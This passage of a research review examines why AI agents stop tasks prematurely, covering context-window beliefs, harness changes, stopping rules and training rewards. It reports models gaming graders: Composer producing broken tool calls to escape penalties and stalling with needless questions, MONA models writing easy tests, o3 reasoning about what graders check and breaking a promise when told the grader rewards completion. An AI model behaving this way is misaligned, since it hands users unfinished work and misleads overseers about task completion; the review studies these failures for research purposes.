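Anthropic observed something similar in about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training runs, where the model reasoned about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task, for example by choosing what to submit based on what a hidden test would probably catch. This supports Fu's claim that models do this, but it also suggests that such explicit reasoning is uncommon, at least in that model and across a very broad range of training tasks.

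Fu's explanation relies on models suspecting that they are being evaluated, but some of the figures in Fu's account fit this poorly. Fu cites OpenAI's finding that a training run aimed purely at capability raised the share of alignment tests in which a model voiced this suspicion from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which are more like coding tasks. In typical conversations with users, GPT-5 thought it might be under evaluation about 10% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 4%. Most early stops in deployment would therefore need another explanation, unless models often suspect evaluation without saying so or have made quick work a habit that no longer depends on the suspicion.

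According to Fu, forcing the agent to loop or training it on better examples considerably reduces premature termination, but the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. If that trend is real, it counts against the idea that agents stop mainly because they have little hope of completing the task, since a stronger model has a better chance of finishing. Lenient grading would better explain the trend, because a stronger model should also be better at judging how little work will pass.

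## Experiments that change the context, the instructions or the stopping rule

Researchers can partly separate the effects of a model, its harness and its prompt by keeping the trained model fixed, changing the conditions it runs under, and checking whether it still stops early.

### A mistaken belief about the context window

Cognition encountered early stopping when it switched its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". The model's estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low.

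Instructions helped only partly. A prompt at the start of the conversation did not stop the model from wrapping up too soon, so Cognition added reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition got better results by turning on a test feature that gave the model a context window of 1 million tokens, while capping its use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

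The agent could not use the extra space, so the improvement probably came from the model's belief that it had more room. A lack of skill, or trouble handling a long history, would have caused the same problems with the larger window. The report is credible, since it comes from engineers who watched the agent closely, but Cognition published no rates, number of runs or description of how it compared the two set-ups. It was also rebuilding much of Devin at the time, so the version with the larger window might have differed in other ways.

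Controlled tests of false budget information are rare. The closest is in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), in which an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, repaired short Python programs. In one condition, the prompt gave a total budget of 1,532 tokens for the task, although the only real token limit was a hidden ceiling of 40,000. With this false statement, the model repaired 76.5% of the programs, compared with 73.5% without it, and used slightly fewer tokens.

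The false budget therefore did not make the model's work worse, but the agent had no stop action, so the experiment can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 would have quit early because of one. The harness returned test results and prompted the model for another version until the code passed or the run reached a limit. Nearly all the failed runs continued to the hidden ceiling, regardless of the budget stated in the prompt.

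Nabi and colleagues also found a problem that affects most experiments with prompts. When they enforced the 1,532-token limit without mentioning it, the model repaired 53.5% of the programs. Announcing the limit raised this to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length, which said that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations, raised it to 60.7%. Someone who compared only the first two figures would conclude that knowing the budget helps. Few of the studies that add an instruction to a prompt include such a placebo.

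Stated budgets can strongly affect agents that choose when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that gather information with tools and then answer. Doubling the budget in their instructions moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, because the agents were stopping at the deadline. They made roughly twice as many calls to a failing source and succeeded no more often.

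Models also differ in how they respond to the same warning. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a tool for summarising their own history and warned them when the context was close to its limit. With a 64,000-token limit, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised their history and carried on.

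The warning in this case was true, and some of Opus's answers may have been complete. But on the document-research questions, Opus scored lower at small limits when it managed its own context than when the harness summarised the history automatically. Sometimes answering too soon could explain the lower scores, but so could removing old material badly.

One line of instructions also made a large difference. Devoto and colleagues normally told the models to consider summarising only once the context was 85% full, and with that line Opus almost never summarised. Without it, Opus summarised regularly, starting at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token limit, and Kimi K3 started at 29% instead of about 84%. This shows that a model may act as though space is short when most of it is free, although summarising early is not the same as quitting.

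### The same tasks in a different harness

The largest effect of changing conditions in this literature comes from SkillHorizon. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50 finance tasks in their standard harness and in OpenAI's Codex. The model's success rate was 18.0% in the standard harness and 84.0% in Codex.

| | Standard harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Written action requests, organised around skills | Direct calls to business operations |
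| Long histories | Summary at about 200,000 tokens | Codex's own automatic summaries |
| Route to the model's provider | One route | A different route |
| Successful tasks | 9 | 42 |
| Failed final answers | 38 | 8 |
| Ran out of tool calls | 3 | 0 |

The tasks, tool-call allowances, acceptance checks and requested level of reasoning were the same. The researchers also disabled Codex's command line, web access and ability to use several agents, so those tools don't explain the agent's success. But three things changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much each one mattered. The instructions may also have differed. The researchers don't say whether the Codex runs included the standard harness's confirmation step and its permission to stop with work unfinished.

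The main SkillHorizon results suggest that the fall in failed final answers, from 38 to 8, was not a cure for early quitting. On finance tasks in the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol met 93.7% of its goals on the smallest tasks and 85.8% on the largest, while its success rate fell from 66.7% to zero. Most of its failures there were probably nearly finished jobs that did not pass the final checks, unlike the documentation task that it left after 11 of 81 pages.

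The harness comparison is therefore strong evidence that a benchmark's success rate depends on the harness as well as the model, but weak evidence about quitting. Running the documentation tasks in Codex would be more informative. If GPT-5.6 Sol published most of the 81 pages there, something in the standard harness would have contributed to its early stop.

Training could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex or something similar, so the model might have learned when to stop in that setting but judge this badly in others. *WideSWE*'s results fit this idea, since the same model did worse in Claude Code than in Codex.

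### Requiring evidence before an agent may stop

A harness can also refuse to let an agent finish until it has shown that the work is done. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tests a strict version called Evidence-Carrying Termination. Suppose a task asks how much sales in the northern region rose between March and April. Before the run, someone writes a contract which states that the answer needs one number, that the number must come from the region's records for those two months, and that the agent must obtain it by subtraction. During the run, the harness logs every tool call and its result. To finish, the agent submits a certificate containing its answer, the log entries it relied on and the operation it used. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, then checks that

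1. the certificate belongs to this task and this log;
2. it fills every required slot and adds no forbidden ones;
3. each log entry it cites exists, records a successful call, and covers the right region and dates;
4. the contract allows the operation;
5. repeating the operation on the logged values gives the same answer.

If any check fails, the run continues and the agent learns the reason.

Liu compared this rule with a copy of an existing controller that uses a critic to decide whether the work is complete. The main comparison used 22 small artificial tasks. Each run began partway through a task, either with all the evidence in place or with something missing that the agent could still obtain, and Liu ran each task three times from each starting point. When something was missing, the agent stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs under the critic-based controller and in none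 of 66 under the evidence requirement.

The zero is unsurprising, because the rule exists to reject unsupported answers. Neither system wrongly blocked an answer from an agent that started with all the evidence, so the totals imply that agents starting with something missing reached a supported answer in 31 of 66 runs under the evidence requirement and 26 of 66 under the controller. Blocking 40 premature stops therefore produced only about five more finished tasks. In most of the other runs, the agent presumably used up its four decisions without finding what it needed. The user is still better off, because a visible failure is less harmful than a false finish.

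On average, each run took 0.90 more turns than under the controller, nearly doubling the number. It also used 4,653 more tokens, took 2.34 seconds longer and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. These increases are small for short tasks, but a job with thousands of steps could need a very large certificate.

A language model that read the whole record did worse as a judge than the fixed program. It let agents stop prematurely in 18 of 66 runs and kept them from stopping in 21 of the 66 runs where they already had the evidence. The fixed program made neither mistake, but someone first had to write down exactly what a complete answer needed. That would be fairly easy for SkillHorizon's documentation tasks, because the goal already lists the pages. It would be much harder for a new piece of software, and a stub could satisfy a contract that required only passing tests.

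All the runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already old when the study appeared. More importantly for the comparison with classical exploits, the rule changes what happens when an agent tries to stop. The count of premature stops would be zero even if agents were as inclined to stop early as before.

### Permission to give up

The oldest experiment of this kind is in *WebArena* (2023), where Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 812 tasks on realistic websites, 36 of which were impossible. One sentence in the prompt told the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed a task could not be done. With this hint, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible.

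The researchers then removed the hint. GPT-4's success rate rose from 8.63% to 13.02% on feasible tasks, a gain of about 34 tasks, and fell from 77.78% to 44.44% on impossible ones, a loss of 12. The model and its training had not changed, so the hint caused much of the giving up.

But the hint had made GPT-4 abandon about 426 feasible tasks, and removing it gained only 34 successes. GPT-4 would have failed most of the abandoned tasks even if it had continued, so quitting did little damage to its score. Current agents are far more capable, so the same mistake would now lose many more successes.

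*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* suggests that the underlying problem persisted in 2026. Agents that were allowed to stop did so with little regard to what they had found. When the researchers stated an explicit stopping rule, the evidence only partly determined when the agents stopped. An instruction that allows an agent to give up needs to specify when, as the guide to Opus 5.5 does, but the agent may still not follow it.

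The exit for faulty tasks in *ImpossibleBench* worked better, because agents mostly used it instead of cheating. The two results are compatible because every task with that exit in the main experiment was impossible, so an agent could hardly use it wrongly, whereas about 96% of WebArena's tasks were feasible. Whether permission to stop helps or hurts depends on how many tasks should be abandoned and how well the agent can recognise them.

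### Forced continuation

Researchers can also remove the option of stopping. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did this in *s1* (2025) with a model that reasons at length before it answers. When the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their software replaced the marker with the word "Wait". The model then had to continue, and it often rechecked its work. In one example, it had miscounted the letters in a word and then corrected itself.

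Forcing the model to continue reasoning raised its score on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition from 15 to 17 (50% to 57%). The gain levelled off after several forced continuations, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. In a separate comparison, the model solved one more problem than it did when stopping normally if the end of its reasoning was suppressed twice and "Wait" was inserted. Suppressing the end twice without inserting any text did not increase the number of problems solved.

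Forced continuation in *s1* gained only two problems out of 30, but it gives a direct estimate of how much more work would have improved the result, which a trace that ends early cannot provide. An agent with 70 pages left to publish would presumably gain far more, but SkillHorizon's confirmation step only asked such an agent to reconsider, whereas the software in *s1* forced the model to continue.

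The model in *s1* learned to reason at length by imitating 1,000 worked examples, without any reinforcement learning at that stage. It could therefore have learned when to stop from the length of those examples. A reward for stopping is not needed to explain why it sometimes stopped too soon.

*BAGEN* (2026) tested the opposite intervention, ending a run as soon as the model predicted that the run could not succeed. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models' predictions of failure were usually correct. Stopping when success is unlikely can be a sensible use of resources, and an experimenter who forces every agent to continue will spend tokens on many failed runs to rescue a few successful ones.

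### Reasoning effort on the hardest puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They reported that the models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles became harder, but began to use fewer near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their output limits. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

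Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), blamed much of the collapse on the test. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every move. Some wrote that they were cutting the list short to save space. The test also marked models as wrong on some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

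The reply is right about the impossible puzzles, and it shows that a model may stop short of writing out a solution that it could generate. But its program test was small, and it was easier than listing every move because many textbooks contain a standard program for the Tower of Hanoi. A model could reproduce that program without being able to keep track of thousands of moves. Output limits also don't explain the failures on short solutions. One model in the Apple study solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31 moves but failed at river crossings that take 11.

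Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues retested both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable river crossings, the models handled versions with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work through the solution in stages. The retest therefore supports the objection about impossible puzzles, but output limits explain only part of the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi.

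In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked directly for models that gave up because the answer was long. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and had a language model search the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. Such statements appeared in 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained such a statement.

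Igbinedion and colleagues argue that these models could have finished but overestimated the tokens they needed. Their own figures cast doubt on this for the largest puzzles. They put each move at about 25 tokens for Claude models and 13 for the others. The results are

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, Claude models | Tokens, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 6,400 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 25,600 | 13,300 |
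| 12 | 4,095 | 102,400 | 53,200 |

The two Claude models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and on this estimate a full answer for 12 disks would have exceeded it. Three of the other four models had limits of 60,000 to about 65,500, which left little room for reasoning. A model's statement that the answer was too long for its limit could therefore have been correct at 12 disks. At eight disks, a full answer would have used about a tenth of the limit or less, so the same statement would have been a poor reason to quit.

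The study also asked the models for token estimates only after they had answered. A model that had already given up might have given a high estimate to match, so the estimates do not show that overestimating made it quit. A better test would give a model the same ten-disk puzzle several times and vary the stated limit between 30,000, 60,000 and 1 million tokens while keeping the real limit fixed. If the model gave up less often as the stated limit rose, its belief about how many tokens it had would be part of the cause, as Cognition concluded for Sonnet 4.5.

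### Which causes the experiments isolate

Each design separates different causes, and none of them changes the reward that shaped the model.

| What the experimenters changed | What the change can isolate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent window size, with usable space fixed | The model's belief about the room it has left | Why it cuts work short when room seems scarce |
| A false budget, with a placebo sentence for real limits | Whether budget information affects the quality of work | Whether it makes an agent quit |
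| The whole harness | The combined effect of everything outside the model | Which part of the harness matters |
| The evidence needed to finish | The effect of blocking unsupported answers | Why the agent tries to stop |
| Permission to give up | How readily an agent calls a task impossible | Where that readiness came from |
| The option of stopping | Whether more work would have helped | Why the model would have stopped |
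| Puzzle difficulty | Very little, because answer length rises and the chance of success falls at the same time | Which of the two reduces effort |

In training, a model learns how to act in each situation it observes, so a tendency learned from reward can appear in some conditions and vanish in others. Even if a larger context window stops an agent from quitting early, reward may still have taught it to quit when the window is smaller.

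The lenient grader from the earlier examples passes unfinished work 60% of the time and finished work 65% of the time. In this example, a run that hits the context limit counts as a failure. When the context window looks almost full and the agent faces a 30% risk of being cut off, continuing gives it a 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 chance of passing, compared with 0.60 for handing in unfinished work. With plenty of room, the risk is close to zero and continuing gives it a chance of about 0.65. Training would teach the agent to stop early in the first situation and finish in the second. If somebody later made the window look larger, the early stopping would disappear, even though the reward had caused it.

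In a classical example from Pardo and colleagues, the simulated robot Hopper learned to jump forward just before the time limit. If its clock had shown the wrong time, the robot would probably have jumped at the wrong moment. That would show that the clock triggers the jump, even though the robot learned to jump because it was rewarded for distance.

Fine-tuning on examples in which other agents wrapped up near a limit could teach the same tendency, and Cognition's result would look the same either way. Devoto and colleagues suggest that penalties for long runs may have taught Kimi K3 to save tokens while it still had space, but they did not test this.

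To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary both the training and the conditions. They could train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for hitting the limit and one without, and then tell both that their context window is the same size, smaller than it really is. If only the penalised copy rushed to finish, the penalty would be the likely cause. If both did, the tendency would probably have come from earlier training.

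## Studies of training: is early stopping learned from reward or inherited?

No published study appears to have run that experiment on early stopping. Several studies have changed one part of a model's training and recorded the effect, and their results help narrow down the cause.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A model may stop too soon because it imitates the lengths of its training examples, because it adapted to limits on its runs during training, because its reward favoured stopping, or because it misclassifies an unfinished task as complete.

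| Explanation | When early stopping should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated lengths | Before reinforcement learning | Longer examples, with the same reward |
| Limits in training | During training with a tight limit | A looser limit, or accurate information about it |
| Reward for stopping | During reinforcement learning | A stricter grader or no length penalty |
| Misjudged completion | At any stage, mainly where the missing work is hard to see | Better evidence of what remains |

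These causes can combine. Reinforcement learning strengthens things a model already does at least occasionally, so rewarding quitting can only make it more common if the model already quits sometimes. Suppose a model quits in 2% of attempts before reinforcement learning, and each round of training multiplies the odds of quitting by 1.05 because quitting scores slightly better. After 72 rounds, it quits in about 41% of attempts. With the same reward and number of rounds, a model that started at 0.01% would quit in only about 0.3%.

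Reward may explain most of a model's early stopping even if the model already stopped early before reinforcement learning. An increase during reinforcement learning also leaves open whether the behavior started earlier. To determine how much each stage of training contributes, one has to measure how much the rate of early stopping changes during that stage.

### Lengths learned by imitation

*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared otherwise identical neural networks, some of which were trained to predict an end-of-sequence token, the kind of token that ends a language model's turn. On three tasks, every network had to produce sequences longer than those it had trained on and was forced to continue to the correct length. The networks trained to predict the token did consistently worse. Their internal states tracked how much they had already produced in a way that did not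 carry over to unfamiliar lengths.

Imitation can thus tie how long a model works to the lengths it has seen, without any reward for stopping. The result also makes experiments that force a model to continue harder to interpret. A model pushed past its usual length may do badly because the length is unfamiliar, not because the remaining work is hard. But these networks predate today's agents, and each output was a single sequence.

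Fine-tuning examples seem to similarly limit how much chat models write. According to *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024), outputs of more than 2,000 words make up 0.1% of chat fine-tuning data. *LongWriter* (2024) raised its models' limit to between 10,000 and 20,000 words by adding longer examples. Fewer than 100 of the examples had 20,000 words or more, which the paper gives as the likely reason that the models could not write more.

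An agent's run consists of many short messages, so a limit on the length of one text doesn't directly limit the number of tool calls. The equivalent problem for an agent would be having too few training examples with thousands of calls. This might explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on SkillHorizon, but its training data is private.

In December 2023, some users guessed that GPT-4 had become lazier because it had learned from its training text that people slow down before the holidays. One early test seemed to support this "winter break" theory, but attempts to replicate the result failed, so the episode is not good evidence that models inherit early stopping.

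### Limits that agents meet in training

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), which trained web-browsing agents with different step limits. The first experiment used limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps on WebArena tasks. Every agent received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no length penalty. The training kept only the successful runs, made the model more likely to repeat their actions, and then collected new runs.

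The agent trained with a limit of five steps "often terminates prematurely" when it is later allowed many more. Suppose half the training tasks take four steps and half take twelve. With a limit of five, training keeps only runs that end within five steps, so the model never learns from a long run that succeeded. This blurs the distinction between reward and imitation, because the reward selects the runs and the model then imitates them, much as *LongWriter*'s models learned from the lengths of their examples.

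A larger experiment trained copies of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and tested them on 427 web tasks. It also tracked run length on 78 held-out tasks during training.

| Step limit in training | Length of runs during training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained further | – | 55.8% |
| 10 | Fell continuously | 59.1% |
| 30 | Rose sharply | 45.2% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | Fell, then rose as the limit rose | 64.8% |

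All the copies started from the same model and were trained without a length penalty, so neither inheritance alone nor a penalty can explain why runs became shorter in one case and longer in another. A higher limit wasn't enough to make the agent more thorough, since the copy that could take 30 steps from the start came to explore aimlessly and did worse than the original model.

*Thinking vs. Doing* gives no rate of premature stops, so "often" could cover a wide range. Shorter runs can also be more efficient, and the copy with a limit of 10 did improve on the original. In the first experiment, the tightest limit left much less training data, because fewer runs succeeded and the successful ones were shorter.

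*DLER* (2025) describes a similar effect in training, where a hard limit of 4,000 tokens per response led responses to settle at around 2,000. The model learned nothing from hard problems when every response scored zero, so easy problems with short answers dominated the training. Filtering out problems that were too easy or too hard, along with responses that were too long or too short, let the model use more of the 4,000 tokens.

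*Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) attributes some agents' poor performance on long tasks to similar choices. It argues that shortening runs, removing hard tasks and allowing too few attempts per task deprive a model of complete runs in which it recovers from its own errors. If so, developers could improve persistence by changing which runs the model learns from, without changing the outcome reward.

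### Context awareness in Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a rare public statement by a commercial developer about how training affects early stopping. According to the card, more capable models reach the limit of the context window more often during reinforcement learning, so Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of the window it had used. The model learned to wrap up when the limit was close and to reason more persistently when it was further away.

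Anthropic says that this change, "along with others", limited "laziness", by which it means stopping prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners.

The stopping rule suggests one reason the information could help. In the earlier example with a lenient grader, an agent did better to stop when it faced a 30% risk of a cut-off and to finish when there was no risk. Suppose each situation arises in half of the runs. An agent that can't tell them apart faces an average risk of 15%, so continuing gives it a 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.55 chance of passing, compared with 0.60 for handing in unfinished work. It does better to stop every time, even though it should finish the work in the half of the runs that have no risk of a cut-off.

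In this example, the agent stops early in some runs because the reward makes stopping worthwhile, and in the rest because of its ignorance. Anthropic's account fits this mix of causes well, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which the model misjudged how much room it had and the new information corrected it. The other changes might have included a different reward.

The system card gives no figures for laziness before or after the change, and it doesn't describe the other changes or the reward for a run that hit the limit. It supports the view that context limits contribute to early stopping, but it doesn't show how much. Training a model to wrap up near a limit can also cause early stopping, because a model that underestimates its remaining space will wrap up too soon, as Cognition observed with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

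### Rewards that made giving up worthwhile

A clearer case of learning to avoid work comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that releases a version of Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, and can produce an updated version about every five hours.

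At first, the system discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks that it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Suppose that success scores +1 and failure scores −1. With a probability $p$ of success, an honest attempt is worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

A discarded attempt gets zero reward, so breaking the tool call is better whenever $p$ is below one half. Death was attractive to the idealised agent AIμ for the same reason.

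A model can't learn directly from discarded examples. But when training discards broken tool calls and penalizes failed attempts, ordinary attempts at hard tasks become less likely, so broken calls become relatively more likely. Composer presumably learned to make broken calls this way. Cursor fixed this by including them as negative examples, which removes their advantage over ordinary attempts.

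Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and stabilised it by changing the reward.

This is the best published evidence that a reward can teach a deployed language model to hand back work undone. Cursor reports that the reward favoured the behaviour, that training on it produced the behaviour, and that changing the reward stopped the decline in edits. But the account is short and gives no rates for either behaviour, and Cursor didn't train a second copy with the old reward for comparison. The cases also concern interactive work, where the user can ask again, so they don't show that a similar reward explains why agents abandon long unattended tasks. A similar reward might explain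 the unnecessary questions that users of other models complain about, although those models come from different developers with different rewards.

### A controlled shortcut in a coding task

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a model on the same rewards. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. It earned up to one point for valid and correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered, and up to one point for the share of its own tests that its code passed. It lost a small amount for writing fewer than ten tests and for writing long code.

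Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step credit for the reward the code earns later. MONA, the method the study proposes, trains each step only on that step's own reward. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the code then earns 0.95 on easy tests and 0.5 on thorough ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards total 1.85 for easy tests and 1.4 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. With MONA, both kinds earn 0.9 in the test-writing step, so the model has no reason to prefer easy ones.

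In ten training runs for each method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote simple tests and code that passed them, but the code did badly on thorough hidden tests. Models trained with MONA received less reward from their own tests and did better on the hidden ones. Both groups of models tried the shortcut during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

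This is strong evidence that a reward can teach a language model to write stub-like code, because the shortcut went away when the researchers changed how training assigned credit. It is weaker evidence about early stopping, since every run had exactly two steps and the model could not end it sooner. The researchers also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, because without this prompt it was already too good at the problems to improve much. They believe the prompt affected what the model explored and learned, so the shortcut might be less common in normal training.

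The study also includes a stalling exploit in a small grid world. A simple program earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. A program that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box to keep the episode going, then pushes both boxes into the hole. The reward for the second box offsets 100 steps of penalty, and the detour takes far fewer. With MONA, the program did not learn to do this.

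The same change to training removed both a stub-like shortcut in a language model and a stalling exploit in a classical learning program. Both depended on an early step getting credit for a later reward that it made easier to collect. The researchers built the two environments to contain these exploits, so the results show that the same incentive can produce both, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

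### Varying the length penalty

Several studies have compared training with and without a length penalty. *FrogNano* (2026) trained a small coding agent with a reward that depends on the number of tokens $n$ in a successful run:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

Here $N$ is the length allowed without penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty kept the average number of tokens down throughout training, which shows that a length penalty can change how much an agent writes. But a shorter successful run is not a premature stop, and failed runs score zero whatever their length.

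*FrogNano* also gives a reward of 0.5, instead of the usual zero, to a run that has solved the task but hits a limit before the agent submits. This weakens the incentive to submit early. With the lenient grader and a 10% risk of a cut-off, the expected reward was 0.585 for continuing and 0.60 for stopping. If a cut-off run's work is as likely to pass as finished work, half credit adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.0325, which raises the expected reward for continuing to about 0.62 and makes it the better choice.

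*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared a length penalty with forced interruptions, which insert a sentence saying that time is up at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. Replacing the interruptions with the penalty did not improve performance. The penalty applied only to correct answers, so it gave the model no incentive to fail quickly. The comparison measured overall performance, so it can't show whether the model gave up more often.

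*ESTAR* (2026) deliberately rewards early stopping. As the model reasons, it can mark points where it could stop. During training, the software forces an answer at each marked point and looks for the earliest one that gives the correct answer. The reward then encourages the model to stop there. This is reasonable for a question with a known answer, but if a coding agent's tests were incomplete, the same method would reward it for stopping at a stub that passed them.

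### Training and beliefs about the grader

One objection to Fu's account of imagined graders was that OpenAI's o3, while being trained purely for capability, never voiced a suspicion on capability tests that it was in an alignment test. But in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI also measured the broader category of any reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored from outside. Such reasoning increased during training on both alignment and capability tests. It also increased in one test where total reasoning length stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

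Reasoning about the grader seems to occur in everyday programming too. In the online discussion of *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, a reply about ordinary bug-fixing describes the model's reasoning as often "obsessed" with what the grader might check.

One of OpenAI's tests gives the model an impossible coding task and checks whether the model falsely claims to have completed it. Late in the capability training, 62.1% of samples on this task contained reasoning about grading or oversight, compared with 58.3% for the released model. These figures don't measure how often the model made false claims. Successful reward hacking remained very low across the training environments, so the model could reason more about its grader without cheating more. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations.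 Fu's explanation is therefore more plausible for training and testing than for ordinary use, unless models act on these beliefs without stating them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether such beliefs affect what a model does. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set implied that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

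| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A second experiment suggests that this was not just because it had absorbed the documents better. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's coding-style preferences and another authority's, models followed the grader more as training continued. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

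This is the closest published comparison of one model at different stages of reinforcement learning. It does not measure early stopping, and in the promise test a belief about the grader made the late checkpoint complete more work. A model that acts on such beliefs should quit early only if it expects the grader to miss the unfinished part. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a model documents that describe graders as running a few basic tests, giving another copy documents that describe them as checking every requirement, and counting how often each copy stops early or leaves a stub.

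The comparison also can't show which rewards made o3 more sensitive, because both checkpoints come from the same training run. A result from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, is more useful for that question. The model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. Rewarding one kind of shortcut therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in general.

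A model's written reasoning may understate the effect. Anthropic's figure of about 0.1% of training runs for Claude Opus 4.8 covered only explicit reasoning about satisfying a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite the same model's system card as finding internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled runs, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. The two figures measure different things, since being aware of a grader is a much weaker condition than working to satisfy it.

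### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would follow one model through its training and vary only the reward for stopping.

1. Give the same long tasks to the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and the model after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model may need worked examples in its prompt before it can use the tools.
2. Train four copies of the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, with either a strict or a lenient grader, and with or without a length penalty. Keep the tasks, limits and amount of training the same, and repeat each version several times.
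3. Test all the copies on new tasks with a generous budget and no penalty. Count how often each one stops with work unfinished, and separate false finishes from open abandonment.
4. Swap the rewards, continue training, and see whether the behaviour changes with them.

With the earlier figures for the two graders and a penalty of 0.1, reward favors handing in partial work on tasks that could be finished in only one of the four copies, the one with both a lenient grader and a penalty. In the copy with a strict grader and a penalty, reward favors giving up on nearly hopeless tasks. If these two copies stopped early where the rule predicts and the others did not, reward would be the likely cause. If all four stopped about as often as the fine-tuned model, they probably inherited the habit. If early stops were concentrated in tasks where the missing work is hard to see, that would suggest misjudgement.

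To test imitation properly, the experiment would also need to compare copies fine-tuned on either short or long example runs before any reinforcement learning. Testing the effect of limits would need another comparison, because every copy in the main experiment would have the same limits.

Published studies each contain part of this design.

| Study | What changed in training | What the study measured |
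|---|---|---|
| *Thinking vs. Doing* | Step limit | Length of runs and success, with premature stops only described |
| *FrogNano* | Length penalty | Tokens per run |
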